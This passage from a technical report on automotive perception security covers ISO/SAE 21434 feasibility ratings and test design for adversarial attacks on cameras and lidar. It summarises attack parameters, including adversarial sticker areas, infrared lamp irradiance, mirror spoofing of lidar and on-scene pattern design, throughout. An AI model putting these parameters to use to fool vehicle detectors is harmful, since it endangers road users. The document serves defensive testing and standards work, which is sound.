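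The sticker attacker, rated high under the points method, would thus drop to very low under the vector method. An analyst could object that nobody touches the vehicle and choose "adjacent", which gives medium. Neither category fits well, because the attack reaches the car as light, not through a network or a socket. For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of 5 for high feasibility and 2 for very low. One company might therefore budget for sign tests while another records the same attack as a minor risk.

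Powley and colleagues compared the three methods when the standard was still a draft and, according to Costantino and colleagues, concluded that they are neither equivalent nor interchangeable. Costantino and colleagues also criticise the lack of thresholds for action, which leaves each company to decide which risks to treat.

For perception attacks, the points method is the only usable one of the three, because it at least covers equipment and access. A requirement that refers to a rating has to specify the method, the points and the edition. The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. ISO/IEC (2026) published a new edition of that standard in May. A second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is also in preparation, according to a presentation by the supplier Eaton (2025).

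### Adjusting the risk for detection

Neither the five factors nor the risk value takes account of whether the vehicle notices an attack. ud din and Ahmed proposed a correction in November 2026. They started from one of the standard's example formulas:

risk = 1 + impact × feasibility,

in which severe impact and high feasibility multiply to 4 and give the maximum risk of 5. They then added an evasion factor:

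adjusted risk = 1 + impact × feasibility × evasion.

Evasion is the share of attacked data samples that the vehicle's best monitor does not flag. An attack on the lane position raised alarms in at most 2.4 per cent of samples, while an attack that replayed old sensor data raised alarms in 79 per cent. Both had a risk of 5 before the adjustment for evasion. After it, the lane-position attack had a risk of 4.91 and the replay attack had a risk of 1.83.

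The proposal is not part of the standard, and ud din and Ahmed tested it only on a simulated car network. For attacks with light, it could use the results of Sato and colleagues' speckle check, which detected 96 per cent of infrared laser reflections on signs. If each reflection counts as a sample, evasion is 0.04 and a risk of 5 falls to 1 + 4 × 0.04 = 1.16. But an attacker can switch to the cheap lamp, which this check does not catch, and the risk returns to 5. The manufacturer would therefore have to calculate evasion for the attack that its monitors detect least reliably.

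An alarm also doesn't keep the car in its lane. In the simulation, one easily detected attack froze the reported position and sent the car almost 64 m off course, yet its adjusted risk was only 2.35. Lowering the risk because an attack is easy to detect makes sense only if the vehicle reacts to the alarm in time, for example by slowing down and relying on another sensor. A test would have to measure this reaction. The evasion factor also concerns monitors inside the vehicle, so it doesn't measure whether passers-by find a sticker suspicious.

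### A target for the remaining feasibility

The joint ISO and SAE working group has been drafting a supplement, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, since November 2022. It covers targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the rating an attack should have after the manufacturer adds protection. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, Wooderson (2025) describes TAF as a way to specify the expected strength of security controls, and expected it to appear in an annex for information only.

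In *Overview of PAS 8475*, Lightman gives the example of a carmaker ordering a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The carmaker asks for "TAF 1", meaning that protection must reduce the feasibility of a given attack path to medium. The supplier can work towards this target without seeing the whole system's architecture.

Such a target would not be enough for a camera. A supplier that reads "TAF 1" does not know whether to expect a 5 W or a 50 W lamp, and its laboratory may test with a different lamp from the carmaker's. The two companies would also have to agree on the list of attacks and their physical limits.

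The supplement's other subject is the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), which determines how thoroughly engineers have to work and check. The original standard's example gives physical attacks the lowest level available for each degree of impact. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) proposes an approach for the draft's three levels in which CAL1 requires no cybersecurity assessment, while CAL2 and CAL3 require one by an independent person. If companies continue to class roadside attacks as physical, these attacks may receive the least scrutiny.

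The supplement is late. In December 2025, Wooderson expected publication in the first quarter of 2026. The German standards body DIN lists it as a draft with a July 2026 edition date in its catalogue entry, *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026). In October, Breier and Hou still described it as "under publication". A manufacturer can already use the idea of a target rating, but should not cite the draft as a finished specification.

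### From a band to physical limits

Extended versions of the TARA can make it less likely that a manufacturer overlooks an attack. At VehicleSec, Woo and Lee presented one for automated driving that produced 38 security checklists, as the USENIX programme notes. A checklist can remind engineers to test infrared light, but the laboratory still needs an irradiance. The following procedure leads from the rating to that number:

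1. Choose the feasibility bands that the vehicle has to withstand.
2. Collect the known attacks in those bands.
3. Record the range of each physical parameter in those attacks.
4. Add a margin.
5. Set a review date.

The choice of bands is a decision about acceptable risk, and measurement cannot replace it. For the remaining feasibility to be low or very low, the vehicle has to withstand every attack that would otherwise rate high or medium, meaning every attack that scores up to 19 points.

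To collect the attacks, the manufacturer has to decide whether to score the effort of the first attacker or of a follower who repeats a known attack. Breier and Hou recommend scoring the follower, because vehicles can stay on the road for well over a decade and published methods become available to others in that time. For a follower with ready-made designs, the stickers might score 1 point, the infrared lamp 8 and the lidar spoofer 18, all within the limit of 19. If the manufacturer scores the first attacker instead, the spoofer gets 37 points and the vehicle does not have to withstand lasers.

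Breier and Hou also offer a rule for leaving attacks out. An attack path is redundant if another path can cause all the same damage and requires no more effort on any of the five factors. The redundant path adds no risk if no change to the vehicle can prevent the other one. This rule does not exclude stickers, even though knocking down a stop sign takes less time, skill and equipment than designing a sticker that hides it. A fallen sign attracts more attention, and it cannot make a car read 80 km/h instead of 30.

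Breier and Hou give an untested hardware countermeasure no credit in the rating, and the same caution makes sense for an untested camera filter or spatial memorization. They require a test, not just documents, when the impact is major or severe and the attack works across many units. A pattern that fools the sign detector shared by a whole fleet would meet both conditions.

Zimmer and colleagues' infrared experiments illustrate the next two steps. If the full output of their 5 and 12 W lamps were spread over 0.5 m² of sign, the irradiance would be 10 to 24 W/m². This is an upper estimate, so the laboratory should measure the irradiance with a real lamp.

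The margin has to cover measurement error and stronger lamps that come onto the market before the next review. With an invented increase of 20 per cent a year in output for the same price, a review after three years and a measurement tolerance of 10 per cent, the limit is

24 × 1.2³ × 1.1 ≈ 46 W/m².

A margin on one parameter affects others. A lamp 1.9 times as strong gives the same contrast in about 1.9 times as much ambient light, so the tests should extend beyond the 12 W lamp's limit of about 1,100 lux to roughly 2,100 lux. As with the lidar lasers, the manufacturer must also keep values from the same experiment together.

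The procedure works less well for other parameters.

| Attack | Range in published tests | What the range leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | Under 10 cm² to about 2,580 cm² | A larger sticker takes hardly more effort, so the upper limit has to come from legibility |
| Infrared lamp | 10 to 24 W/m², as an upper estimate | Stronger lamps are available at a higher price |
| Film over a sensor | 20 degrees | One angle is not a range, so the manufacturer has to check which films are on sale |

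For stickers, the feasibility rating can establish that the vehicle has to withstand them, but not how large they may be.

### Where the derived limits are weak

The points label ordered levels and have no physical unit. "Expert" ranks above "proficient", but nobody has measured whether the difference is worth three points, or whether it is as large as the step from public to restricted knowledge. Adding the points treats these differences as comparable. The infrared lamp and the film on a guarded car both total 14 points, although the two attacks have no physical parameter in common. The lamp's points come from moderate demands on four factors, while the film's come almost entirely from difficult access.

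A single level can also cover large physical differences. A laser pointer that emits 1 mW and a mislabelled one that emits 1 W both count as standard equipment and score 0 points, although the second is a thousand times as powerful. Testers can therefore use the bands to select attacks, but no formula converts a total into watts. Schröder and Breier, whose work Breier and Hou cite, go further and conclude that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort for the machine-learning models in automated driving.

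The list of attacks comes from research papers, which are a biased sample. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception and criticised the limited real-world testing and the focus on short-term effects. Researchers have more reason to publish a new attack that works than an old one that fails, which makes attackers look more successful than they are. They also leave out methods too simple for a paper, such as throwing mud at a camera. Many published distances and speeds reflect the size of a car park or the safety rules of a test site, so an attack that researchers tried only up to 30 km/h may also work at 60 km/h.

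Records of real attacks cannot correct this bias yet. In a keynote at VehicleSec, Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego, said there is little evidence of takeover attacks on cars outside research. André Weimerskirch of the security company Block Harbor said that confirmed incidents largely involve vehicle theft and chip tuning. Thieves and tuners profit from their work, but someone who alters a stop sign usually gains nothing. The lack of incidents may therefore reflect a lack of motive, which the five factors do not measure, and a single person with a motive could carry out an attack.

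Attack-feasibility ratings go out of date as equipment gets cheaper and methods get simpler. Equipment has never been a reliable obstacle. *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023) describes how Petit and colleagues attacked a camera and a lidar with cheap, widely available parts such as laser pointers and LEDs. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can mislead a lidar with a mirror instead of a laser. The mirror can reflect the lidar's pulses onto another object, creating a phantom obstacle, or deflect them so that a real obstacle returns no echo. In the version presented at VehicleSec in 2026, mirrors of 0.18 m², costing less than $60, produced false vehicles and triggered emergency braking.

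A follower might score only 5 points for the mirror attack: 1 for time, 3 for expertise and 1 for access. A threat scenario takes the rating of its most feasible attack, so "someone makes the lidar report a false obstacle" rises to high even if the analyst still rates the laser attack as very low. A limit on laser power would not prevent the mirror attack, so the manufacturer has to add mirror area, angle and distance to the parameters.

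AI could speed up such changes. Weimerskirch expects it to lower the technical and economic threshold for attacks. It could reduce the scores for time and expertise in particular, since an attacker with a capable AI system may no longer need to know how to design a pattern. The effect is large under the example points, where cutting the work from five weeks to one removes 16 points.

A review every three years may be too slow. Breier and Hou reopen a decision when the vehicle's architecture or the range of likely attackers changes, or when someone publishes an attack on a component family that the vehicle uses. For perception, the manufacturer could also reopen it when a camera filter is removed, a new sign detector is released, or the price of suitable lamps or lasers falls below a stated amount. After any of these events, the manufacturer would have to rescore the affected attacks and extend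 the tests if an attack enters a covered band.

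## Making physical attack tests repeatable

If a vehicle passes a sticker test in March and fails it in September, the cause may be a software update, a new batch of stickers or different sunlight. The manufacturer can tell these apart only if the laboratory knows how much its results vary when the vehicle stays the same.

### Agreement within and between laboratories

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the international vocabulary of measurement. Its entries *2.21 measurement repeatability* and *2.25 measurement reproducibility* both concern precision, or how closely repeated measurements agree, but under different conditions. According to AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, repeatability requires measurements taken within a short time at the same place, with the same procedure, operators and equipment, while reproducibility involves different places,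 operators and equipment. The comparison between March and September falls between the two and measures what is called intermediate precision. JCGM adds that a specification should state, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

For attack success rates,

variance between reported rates = variance from chance + variance between laboratories.

Suppose three laboratories each drive 100 passes and report success rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The standard deviation of these results is 10 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 4, so differences between the laboratories account for √(10² − 4²) ≈ 9 points. Driving more passes would reduce only the variation due to chance.

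*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* rebuilt three published hiding attacks before testing them on production cars, because none of the original teams had released their code. The researchers followed the papers, consulted the original teams, and used the same models and distances as the original tests.

| Attack | Reported success | Reproduced success |
|---|---|---|
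| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Two results agree closely, but the rebuilt SIB attack was 24 percentage points more successful than the original. The researchers suspect that differences in the design settings and in the real-world images used to design the patterns caused this gap. If so, they tested a better pattern, and the gap is little evidence of how well the two teams' measurements agree. The teams would have to exchange printed stickers to find that out.

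Results for transfer attacks differed more. The original papers reported success rates of 18.9 per cent for RP2, 46.1 for SIB and 89.8 for FTE. In the new outdoor tests on six other models, the rates were 42.6, 38.9 and 35.7 per cent respectively, reversing the order. Because the target models differed, a laboratory cannot treat a published transfer rate as a property of the attack.

### Printing, material and mounting

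Biton and colleagues designed patches for five objects, including a car and a stop sign, and measured the detectors' confidence from half a metre away. Average confidence was 0.97 for the clean objects and 0.66 when software inserted the patches into the images. With the same patches printed as stickers, it was 0.90, so most of the effect had disappeared. They used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, so expensive equipment does not prevent this loss.

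The researchers attribute the loss partly to colour. In their photographs, 99.34 per cent of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, although 78 per cent also differ between two photographs of an unchanged scene. The comparison also combines the printer's errors with the camera's. A laboratory can separate them by measuring the print itself with a spectrophotometer, which records how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. A common measure of colour error is

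ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²),

where L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b from blue to yellow. If a printed red differs from its target by 2, 2 and 1 units, ΔE is 3.

The acceptable colour error depends on the pattern. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) simulated printing errors by changing colours at random by up to 20 per cent. The success rate of an ordinary patch fell only from 89.4 to 83.3 per cent, but that of a patch restricted to about a quarter of the brightness range fell from 74.2 to 27.3 per cent. Real printers tend to shift similar colours in the same direction rather than at random, so the laboratory should also print and test a few deliberately off-colour copies.

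A colour chart helps check both the printer and the camera. *Fast and Robust Multiple ColorChecker Detection using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes commercial charts with matt fields in specified colours that let users calibrate a camera separately for each type of light. For an attack on a robot, *TRAP* (2026) used a printed colour board to learn how printing and photography change a patch's colours.

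The material and mounting also need limits. A sticker that curls at one edge reflects light differently from a flat one, and a slight rotation can matter more than a tilt. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) reports that a patch placed near several objects still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees, but stopped working when turned more than 20 degrees in its own plane. A drilled template or printed corner marks on the sign would keep the position and rotation the same across tests.

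Archiving the patch file is necessary but does not guarantee that a second print will match. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of printed patches on model vehicles seen from above, keeps the settings, random seed and optimisation history of every design run. Its measurement software still had four faults that produced plausible wrong values instead of error messages. In one case, the software took the sticker size it reported from a settings file instead of from the patch itself. A laboratory can catch such a fault by measuring the finished sticker with a ruler.

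### Light, cameras and the clean baseline

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, built a small rig to keep everything except the chosen variables constant. They pointed a camera with fixed exposure, focus and white balance through a Plexiglas sheet at a green vase. They placed the vase at five distances from the sheet and two sideways positions, and lit it with a halogen or an LED bulb, which gave 20 conditions. In each condition, the detector processed 500 frames for each of three adversarial patches and a plain white square of the same size. They also recorded the vase without a patch, but only in the central position.

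In one condition, a patch hid the vase in all 500 frames under the halogen bulb and in none under the LED, although nobody had touched the patch in between. The bulbs' rated outputs were 390 and 450 lumens, so a lux meter might have shown little difference. The colour or direction of the light must have mattered. The laboratory should therefore record the light's spectrum as well as its illuminance.

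The rig results also show why frame counts exaggerate the amount of evidence. Once the scene was fixed, further frames added almost no information. In 53 of the 80 combinations of patch and condition, the number of detections was either 0 or 500.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero scored each patch by comparing it with the clean scene:

score = average over all conditions of (share of frames with the clean vase detected − share with the patched vase detected).

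The three patches scored 0.536, 0.424 and 0.135, and the white square scored 0.241. Plain paper scored higher than one of the adversarial patches just by covering part of the vase. A vehicle test needs the same control, a plain sticker of the same size in the same place. The score also depends on how well the detector performs without a patch. This detector missed the clean vase in 22 per cent of frames, so even a perfect patch could have scored only about 0.78. The same patch would score higher in a scene that was easier for the detector, so laboratories should publish the clean detection rate with the score.

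Schack and colleagues compared real changes in light with digital imitations of them. They photographed a still indoor scene at 4 to 61 lux with the camera's exposure fixed. The printed patch stopped working once the picture was overexposed, whereas digital brightening didn't change the digital patch's effect. Under coloured light, the digital imitation made the attack look much stronger than it was, with the detector's average precision at 0.14, compared with 0.40 in the real scene.

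Part of that gap may come from the imitation. The researchers chose its settings with a small neural network trained on 23 photographs, and they took the lamp's hue from its phone app without measuring the light. Their lux readings were also far below the 68 to 243 lux they calculated from the images, partly because of where they placed the meter. Two laboratories that specify "60 lux" can therefore create different scenes unless they also specify the meter's position.

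The same study shows that an attack can make results less repeatable. The detector's confidence in a clean tennis racket averaged 0.915, with a standard deviation of 0.003. With a patch, the average fell to 0.134 and the standard deviation rose to 0.162. For a cup and a bottle, the patch reduced the confidence to zero every time. A laboratory that measures repeatability only on clean signs will therefore underestimate the variation in borderline cases.

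Differences between cameras also make tests harder to repeat. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which the cameras' image processing strongly affected how stable an attack was. A reference camera with locked settings, mounted beside the vehicle's own, can show whether the scene has changed. If an archived detector gives the same results on the reference images in March and September but the vehicle reacts differently, the vehicle is the likely cause.

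| Source of variation | How to measure it | What to fix or archive |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Spectrophotometer on a printed colour chart | Patch file, printer, ink and colour profile |
| Material | Gloss meter and thickness gauge | Film type and batch, plus unused prints stored in the dark |
| Mounting | Ruler, protractor and a photograph with a scale | Template for position and rotation |
| Light | Lux meter and spectrometer at the sign | Permitted range, meter position and time of day |
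| Camera | Colour chart photographed before each series | Reference camera with fixed exposure, focus and white balance |
| Software version | Version number and a set of stored test images | Vehicle software and reference detector |
| Scoring | Two people or programs score the same recordings | Definition of a trial, threshold, clean runs and plain-sticker runs |

Some laboratories may want to show patches on a screen instead of printing them. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that physical patch tests are often unsystematic, and displays its patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures under controlled light. With a screen, the laboratory can switch patterns without moving anything. But a screen emits light while a sticker only reflects it, so the laboratory would still have to confirm the important results with prints.

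### The same patch in another scene

Even an exact copy of a sticker can behave differently at another site. To study this, Yuan and Zhang (*AdvScene*, 2026) reconstructed real scenes in 3D from photographs, attached a patch to an object in the reconstruction, and calculated how the patch would look from other positions. They checked the method by printing one patch for each of seven scenes and taking about 305 photographs per scene. They also tried the usual shortcut of pasting a flat, distorted copy of the patch into an image.

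A trial was one image, and it succeeded if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer.

| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | Flat copy | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| 3 m or more, 15 to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
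| All photographs | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The flat copy failed badly in close, oblique views. The reconstruction did much better there, but its overall figure was near-perfect partly because errors cancelled out. It overestimated success by 15 to 17 percentage points from 3 m onwards, where a car reads almost every sign. At steep angles, the success rate was 0.2 per cent in one distance range and 66.9 per cent in the next, which may also reflect different mixtures of scenes.

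Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes with single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, calculating 2,457 views of each. Attacks aimed at one particular wrong answer worked best near the view they had designed the patch for, and weakened as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, the attacks often weakened more on one side than on the other, because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. A laboratory could use a reconstruction of its test track to choose camera positions, but should base its verdict on real drives past the sign. Moving the sign to another site requires at least a short series of new runs.

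### Recordings, hardware and whole vehicles

Dataset tests are the easiest to repeat because stored images can be replayed exactly, but they leave out the vehicle's reaction. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) measured the effect of this omission in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, using 72 digital changes to camera and lidar data, such as blur, simulated fog and missing points. None of these changes was a physical attack, but the comparison of test levels applies to attacks too.

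| Level | What happens | Runs | What can vary between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The software processes a changed recording | 298 | Almost nothing |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The vehicle's computers process replayed data in real time | 298 | Timing |
| Whole vehicle | A Volkswagen Passat drives itself at 20 km/h while software changes the sensor data | 119 | Timing, light, parked cars and the car's own path |

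The dataset results predicted the car's behaviour only moderately well. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on recordings and the failure rate on the road was 0.56. None of the five worst cases on the recordings was among the five worst on the road. A high-pass filter barely changed the steering on recordings but led to a collision near the end of the route. Simulated raindrops changed the steering much more, but the car still finished. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40.

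Recordings cannot reproduce how errors build up on the road. A small steering error moves the car sideways, which changes the next image, which changes the next steering command. Hardware tests do not capture this feedback either, but they reveal delays. Five changes to camera images took longer than the 33 ms available per frame, and two lidar snow simulations took more than 20 seconds per point cloud. A laboratory that inserts recorded attacks into a vehicle's data stream has to measure this delay, or it may end up testing how the car handles late images.

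Whole-vehicle tests need to be repeated. Lambertenghi and colleagues list only one outcome for each change and strength, so chance may explain part of the weak agreement between levels. In a separate experiment, they ran the car with the original camera model three times on a wet road. It failed 42 per cent of the way through the route in one run and 62 per cent in another, and finished the route in the third.

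For sticker tests, the laboratory can combine the three levels by recording real passes, replaying them on the vehicle's computers after each software update, and repeating the road test when the replayed results change. The road test should still decide whether the vehicle meets the requirement.

### How many passes are enough

Suppose an attack succeeds on a share p of all passes, and that the passes are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n passes is

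(1 − p)ⁿ.

To show at 95 per cent confidence that p is below 5 per cent, the laboratory needs enough passes for this chance to be at most 5 per cent when p is exactly 0.05:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The test needs 59 passes without a successful attack. If the true success rate were 5 per cent or more, that result would occur less than one time in 20.

This result applies only to the pattern, sign, software and conditions tested. It provides no evidence about how the vehicle would respond to a different pattern of the same size, so a vehicle that withstands one sticker on 59 passes may fail on the first pass with another.

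The laboratory can allow for one success if it decides to do so before it starts and plans a longer series.

| Success rate to rule out | Passes with no success | Passes with at most one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

The stricter plan can also fail a good vehicle. If the attack's true success rate is 1 per cent, well below the limit, the vehicle has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 passes without a successful attack. Three passes without a successful attack, as in most of the tests on commercial cars, rule out only success rates above 63 per cent.

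Passes are rarely independent. If the laboratory uses one print on one afternoon, every pass shares the same colour errors and nearly the same light. A standard correction for passes in equal groups is

effective passes = total passes ÷ (1 + (passes per group − 1) × correlation within groups).

With six prints, ten passes per print and a correlation of 0.2 between passes of the same print, 60 passes provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. If the attack never succeeds in those 60 passes, the test rules out only success rates above about 13 per cent. Using 20 prints with three passes each would raise the effective number to about 43, but would require more printing and mounting.

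Time also limits the number of passes. The tests of commercial cars took more than two hours per car for 14 signs with three passes each, or about three minutes per pass. At that pace, 59 passes of one sign would take almost three hours, the whole afternoon test period. Repeating this for all 12 altered signs would take about 34 hours per car. The researchers estimated that even 30 passes per sign would take at least 10 hours, during which the light would change completely.

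An indoor hall would solve the lighting problem, but the researchers doubted it could accurately represent outdoor conditions. Outdoors, the laboratory can spread the passes over several days and alternate between the clean sign, the plain sticker and the attack, so that a change in the light affects all three. The laboratory can also use replayed recordings to drop attacks that clearly have no effect, provided it tests a random sample of those on the road.

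### Reusing patterns or designing new ones

A fixed set of printed patches gives the best comparison between laboratories and software versions. Each laboratory can print the same files, check the colours and confirm before testing that the patches produce the expected result on the reference camera and detector. But a good result on a fixed set is weak evidence of security. Nearly all the ready-made attacks failed in the commercial tests, so most cars would have passed with nearly any pattern from that set.

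Fixed patches also go out of date. Once manufacturers know the patterns, they can train their detectors to ignore them without making the detectors more robust to new ones. A pattern designed for one detector can also be useless against another. Biton and colleagues designed projected patterns using YOLOv3. The patterns reduced that detector's confidence by about 85 per cent on average, but reduced the confidence of other detectors by only about 22 per cent. The stop sign pattern made YOLOv3 miss the sign completely but had no effect on three of the other four detectors.

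Designing a new pattern for each vehicle avoids this problem and comes closer to what a capable attacker would do. PAPLA, Biton and colleagues' method, goes further by designing the pattern at the scene. A projector shows a pattern on the object, a camera photographs it, and software adjusts the pattern according to the detector's response. In the laboratory, YOLOv3's confidence in a stop sign was 1.00 with a printed patch and 0 with PAPLA. Outdoors, with a different attack and detector, PAPLA reduced confidence from 0.95 to 0.39. The method works only on stationary objects and needs a response from the detector after each adjustment. Each run also produces its own pattern, so a second laboratory cannot repeat the test exactly.

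A new pattern also makes the result depend on the laboratory's skill. Yuan and Zhang found that patches designed without simulated changes in viewpoint hardly worked outside the original view. A laboratory that omitted this step could pass a vulnerable vehicle. The requirement therefore has to specify the design effort, including access to the model, computing time, simulated views and the number of patterns to try. The laboratory should also show that its method works on the reference detector before testing the vehicle.

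Selecting the best of several patterns creates another bias. Suppose a laboratory tries ten patterns on five passes each, and every pattern has a true success rate of 20 per cent. There is a 45 per cent chance that at least one of them will succeed on three or more passes and so appear to work at least 60 per cent of the time. The laboratory should use these first passes only to choose a pattern, and measure its success rate on new passes.

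A test programme can use both approaches. Results on the fixed set show whether the laboratory's measurements or the vehicle's software have changed, and results on the new patterns determine whether the vehicle meets the limit. When the fixed set becomes too old, the laboratory should test the old set and its replacement on the same vehicle, with the same software, before retiring the old one. Otherwise a drop in the vehicle's performance could mean only that the replacement patches are stronger.

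## Combining the limits into one requirement

Stickers, light, distance and speed all affect the camera during the same approach, so their limits belong in one requirement. The trial audit of a sign reader by BSI, ZF and TÜViT offers a procedure for combining them, although its worst cases existed only in software.

### A trial audit of a sign reader

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues) describes 50 requirements for AI in vehicles, derived from existing safety and security standards. Requirement 7 reads: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." The auditor has to choose and justify a performance measure, a worst case and an allowed error, and must also describe the test and give a verdict.

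The team compared ten driving functions and chose a traffic sign assistant, mainly because it was easy to test. They trained a common image classifier, ResNet-18, on German signs and required an accuracy above 90 per cent in the worst case. On clean images, according to von Twickel, its accuracy exceeded 99 per cent. When software added heavy rain to 2,580 images, the classifier identified 2,031 correctly (78.7 per cent). Its accuracy was 21.4 per cent under projected gradient descent (PGD), a digital attack that changes pixel values step by step to increase the classifier's error.

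The PGD attack had a "perturbation budget of 0.3", with no norm or unit. If this is an L∞ limit on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each pixel value could change by about 76 of 255 steps, more than nine times the usual budget of 8. The rain intensity also had no physical unit, such as millimetres per hour. Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that physical attacks pose a larger threat and testing against them is more important.

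To make the audit physical, the team would have to replace the budget with threat parameters and the stored images with a real sign in front of the vehicle's camera. They would also have to test the detector, because the audit assumed that the software had already found and cropped the sign. Instead of accuracy on single images, they would have to measure how the vehicle reacts over a complete pass. The 90 per cent threshold was only an example, and a car that missed one stop sign in ten would be dangerous.

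BSI has continued this work. It submitted *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to a UN working party on vehicles. In July 2026 it published a draft framework for auditing AI systems in general, as usd's *A5* (2026) reports.

### A draft for one stop sign

The following draft applies Requirement 7 to an automated car approaching a stop sign 0.76 m wide on a 50 km/h road. It covers attacks that use stickers, an infrared lamp or both to hide the sign from the car. The attacker knows the published research and public models, but not the vehicle's software.

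"On a dry road, the vehicle shall stop before the line at a stop sign altered within the limits below, if the share of drivers who read the altered sign correctly within two seconds is no more than five percentage points lower than for the clean sign."

| Parameter | Bound and unit | Instrument | Tolerance | Reason | Evidence or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sticker area | At most 480 cm², a tenth of the sign face | Ruler | ± 10 cm² | Should leave the sign readable | Choice, subject to the panel of drivers |
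| Number of stickers | 1 to 4 | Count | None | Four well-placed stickers did more harm than one of the same total area | Evidence from digital images for using several, choice to stop at four |
| Infrared irradiance at the sign, at 808 nm | At most 46 W/m² | Radiometer | ± 10% | Cheap lamp, plus a margin for three years | Estimate from a real lamp for 24 W/m², choice for the margin |
| Ambient light at the sign | 200 to 30,000 lux | Lux meter | ± 10% | Dusk to a sunny afternoon | Evidence that light changes the result, choice of both ends |
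| Turn of the sign about its post | 0 to 30 degrees | Angle gauge | ± 2 degrees | Posts twist, and the sign looks 13% narrower at 30 degrees | Choice |
| Speed of approach | 20 to 50 km/h | Satellite speed logger | ± 1 km/h | Slow traffic up to the speed limit | Evidence from simulation that speed matters, choice of the lower end |

Distance needs no row because every pass starts 80 m from the sign and continues to the line.

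The pass criterion applies to each combination of values the laboratory tests. The vehicle must stop before the line on all 59 passes, which rules out an attack success rate of 5 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. Both percentages are choices, and they determine the number of passes. The same software must also ignore, on 59 passes, a poster that at most a quarter of drivers take for a stop sign, so that a manufacturer cannot meet the criterion by making the car stop for anything red.

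The review date is 1 December 2029, with yearly checks of lamp prices and newly published attacks. This schedule matches the three-year margin in the infrared limit. It also matches UN Regulation No. 155, which requires manufacturers to renew their cybersecurity management certificate every three years, with additional checks each year (Audi, 2025).

The evidence varies in strength. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels of concreteness for research on AI security, from theory with no particular application to a weakness exploited in practice. None of the draft's figures reaches the highest level. The finding about four stickers comes from a classifier run on digital images, and the production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* withstood 28 of 30 combinations. A manufacturer could record the level beside each bound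 and review those with the weakest evidence first.

### When separate limits mislead

Separate maxima can describe an attack that nobody can mount. In the draft, 46 W/m² across the 0.5 m² sign requires 23 W of infrared light. Suppose the lamp lights exactly this area from 2 m away, and another clause allows it to stand up to 10 m away. With the same lens, the beam would cover 12.5 m² at 10 m, so keeping the irradiance at 46 W/m² would take 575 W. A laboratory that combined the two maxima would be testing a lamp 25 times as powerful as the one behind the limit. A joint limit prevents this:

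irradiance × lit area ≤ 23 W.

One person can attach 480 cm² of stickers and still switch on the lamp at full power, so the same reasoning does not justify a trade-off between them. The laboratory has to test the maximum sticker area and full lamp power together.

Two moderate changes can also do more harm together than either does alone. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, tested sign classifiers on digitally altered images. They counted an image as robust only if the classifier identified it correctly under every alteration they tried within a given range. In one example, 94.7 per cent of images were robust to shifting and 93.0 per cent to scaling, but only 85.5 per cent to both at once.

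Shifting alone made 5.3 per cent of the images fail and scaling alone 7.0 per cent, so at most 12.3 per cent failed under either change alone. Combining the two made 14.5 per cent fail. If the ranges were the same in all three tests, at least 2.2 per cent of the images failed only under the combination, and separate tests would have missed these failures.

### Altered signs in fog and low light

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combined bad weather with stop signs altered in contrast, texture and colour in the driving simulator CARLA. A car approached the sign at 30 mph, and five detectors each gave a confidence score. The approach counted as safe if the average score was at least 0.75 when the car was 25.55 m from the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road, and stayed at least that high from there on.

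| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sign, clear weather, high sun | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, "sun glare" | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, fog setting 71%, low sun | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |
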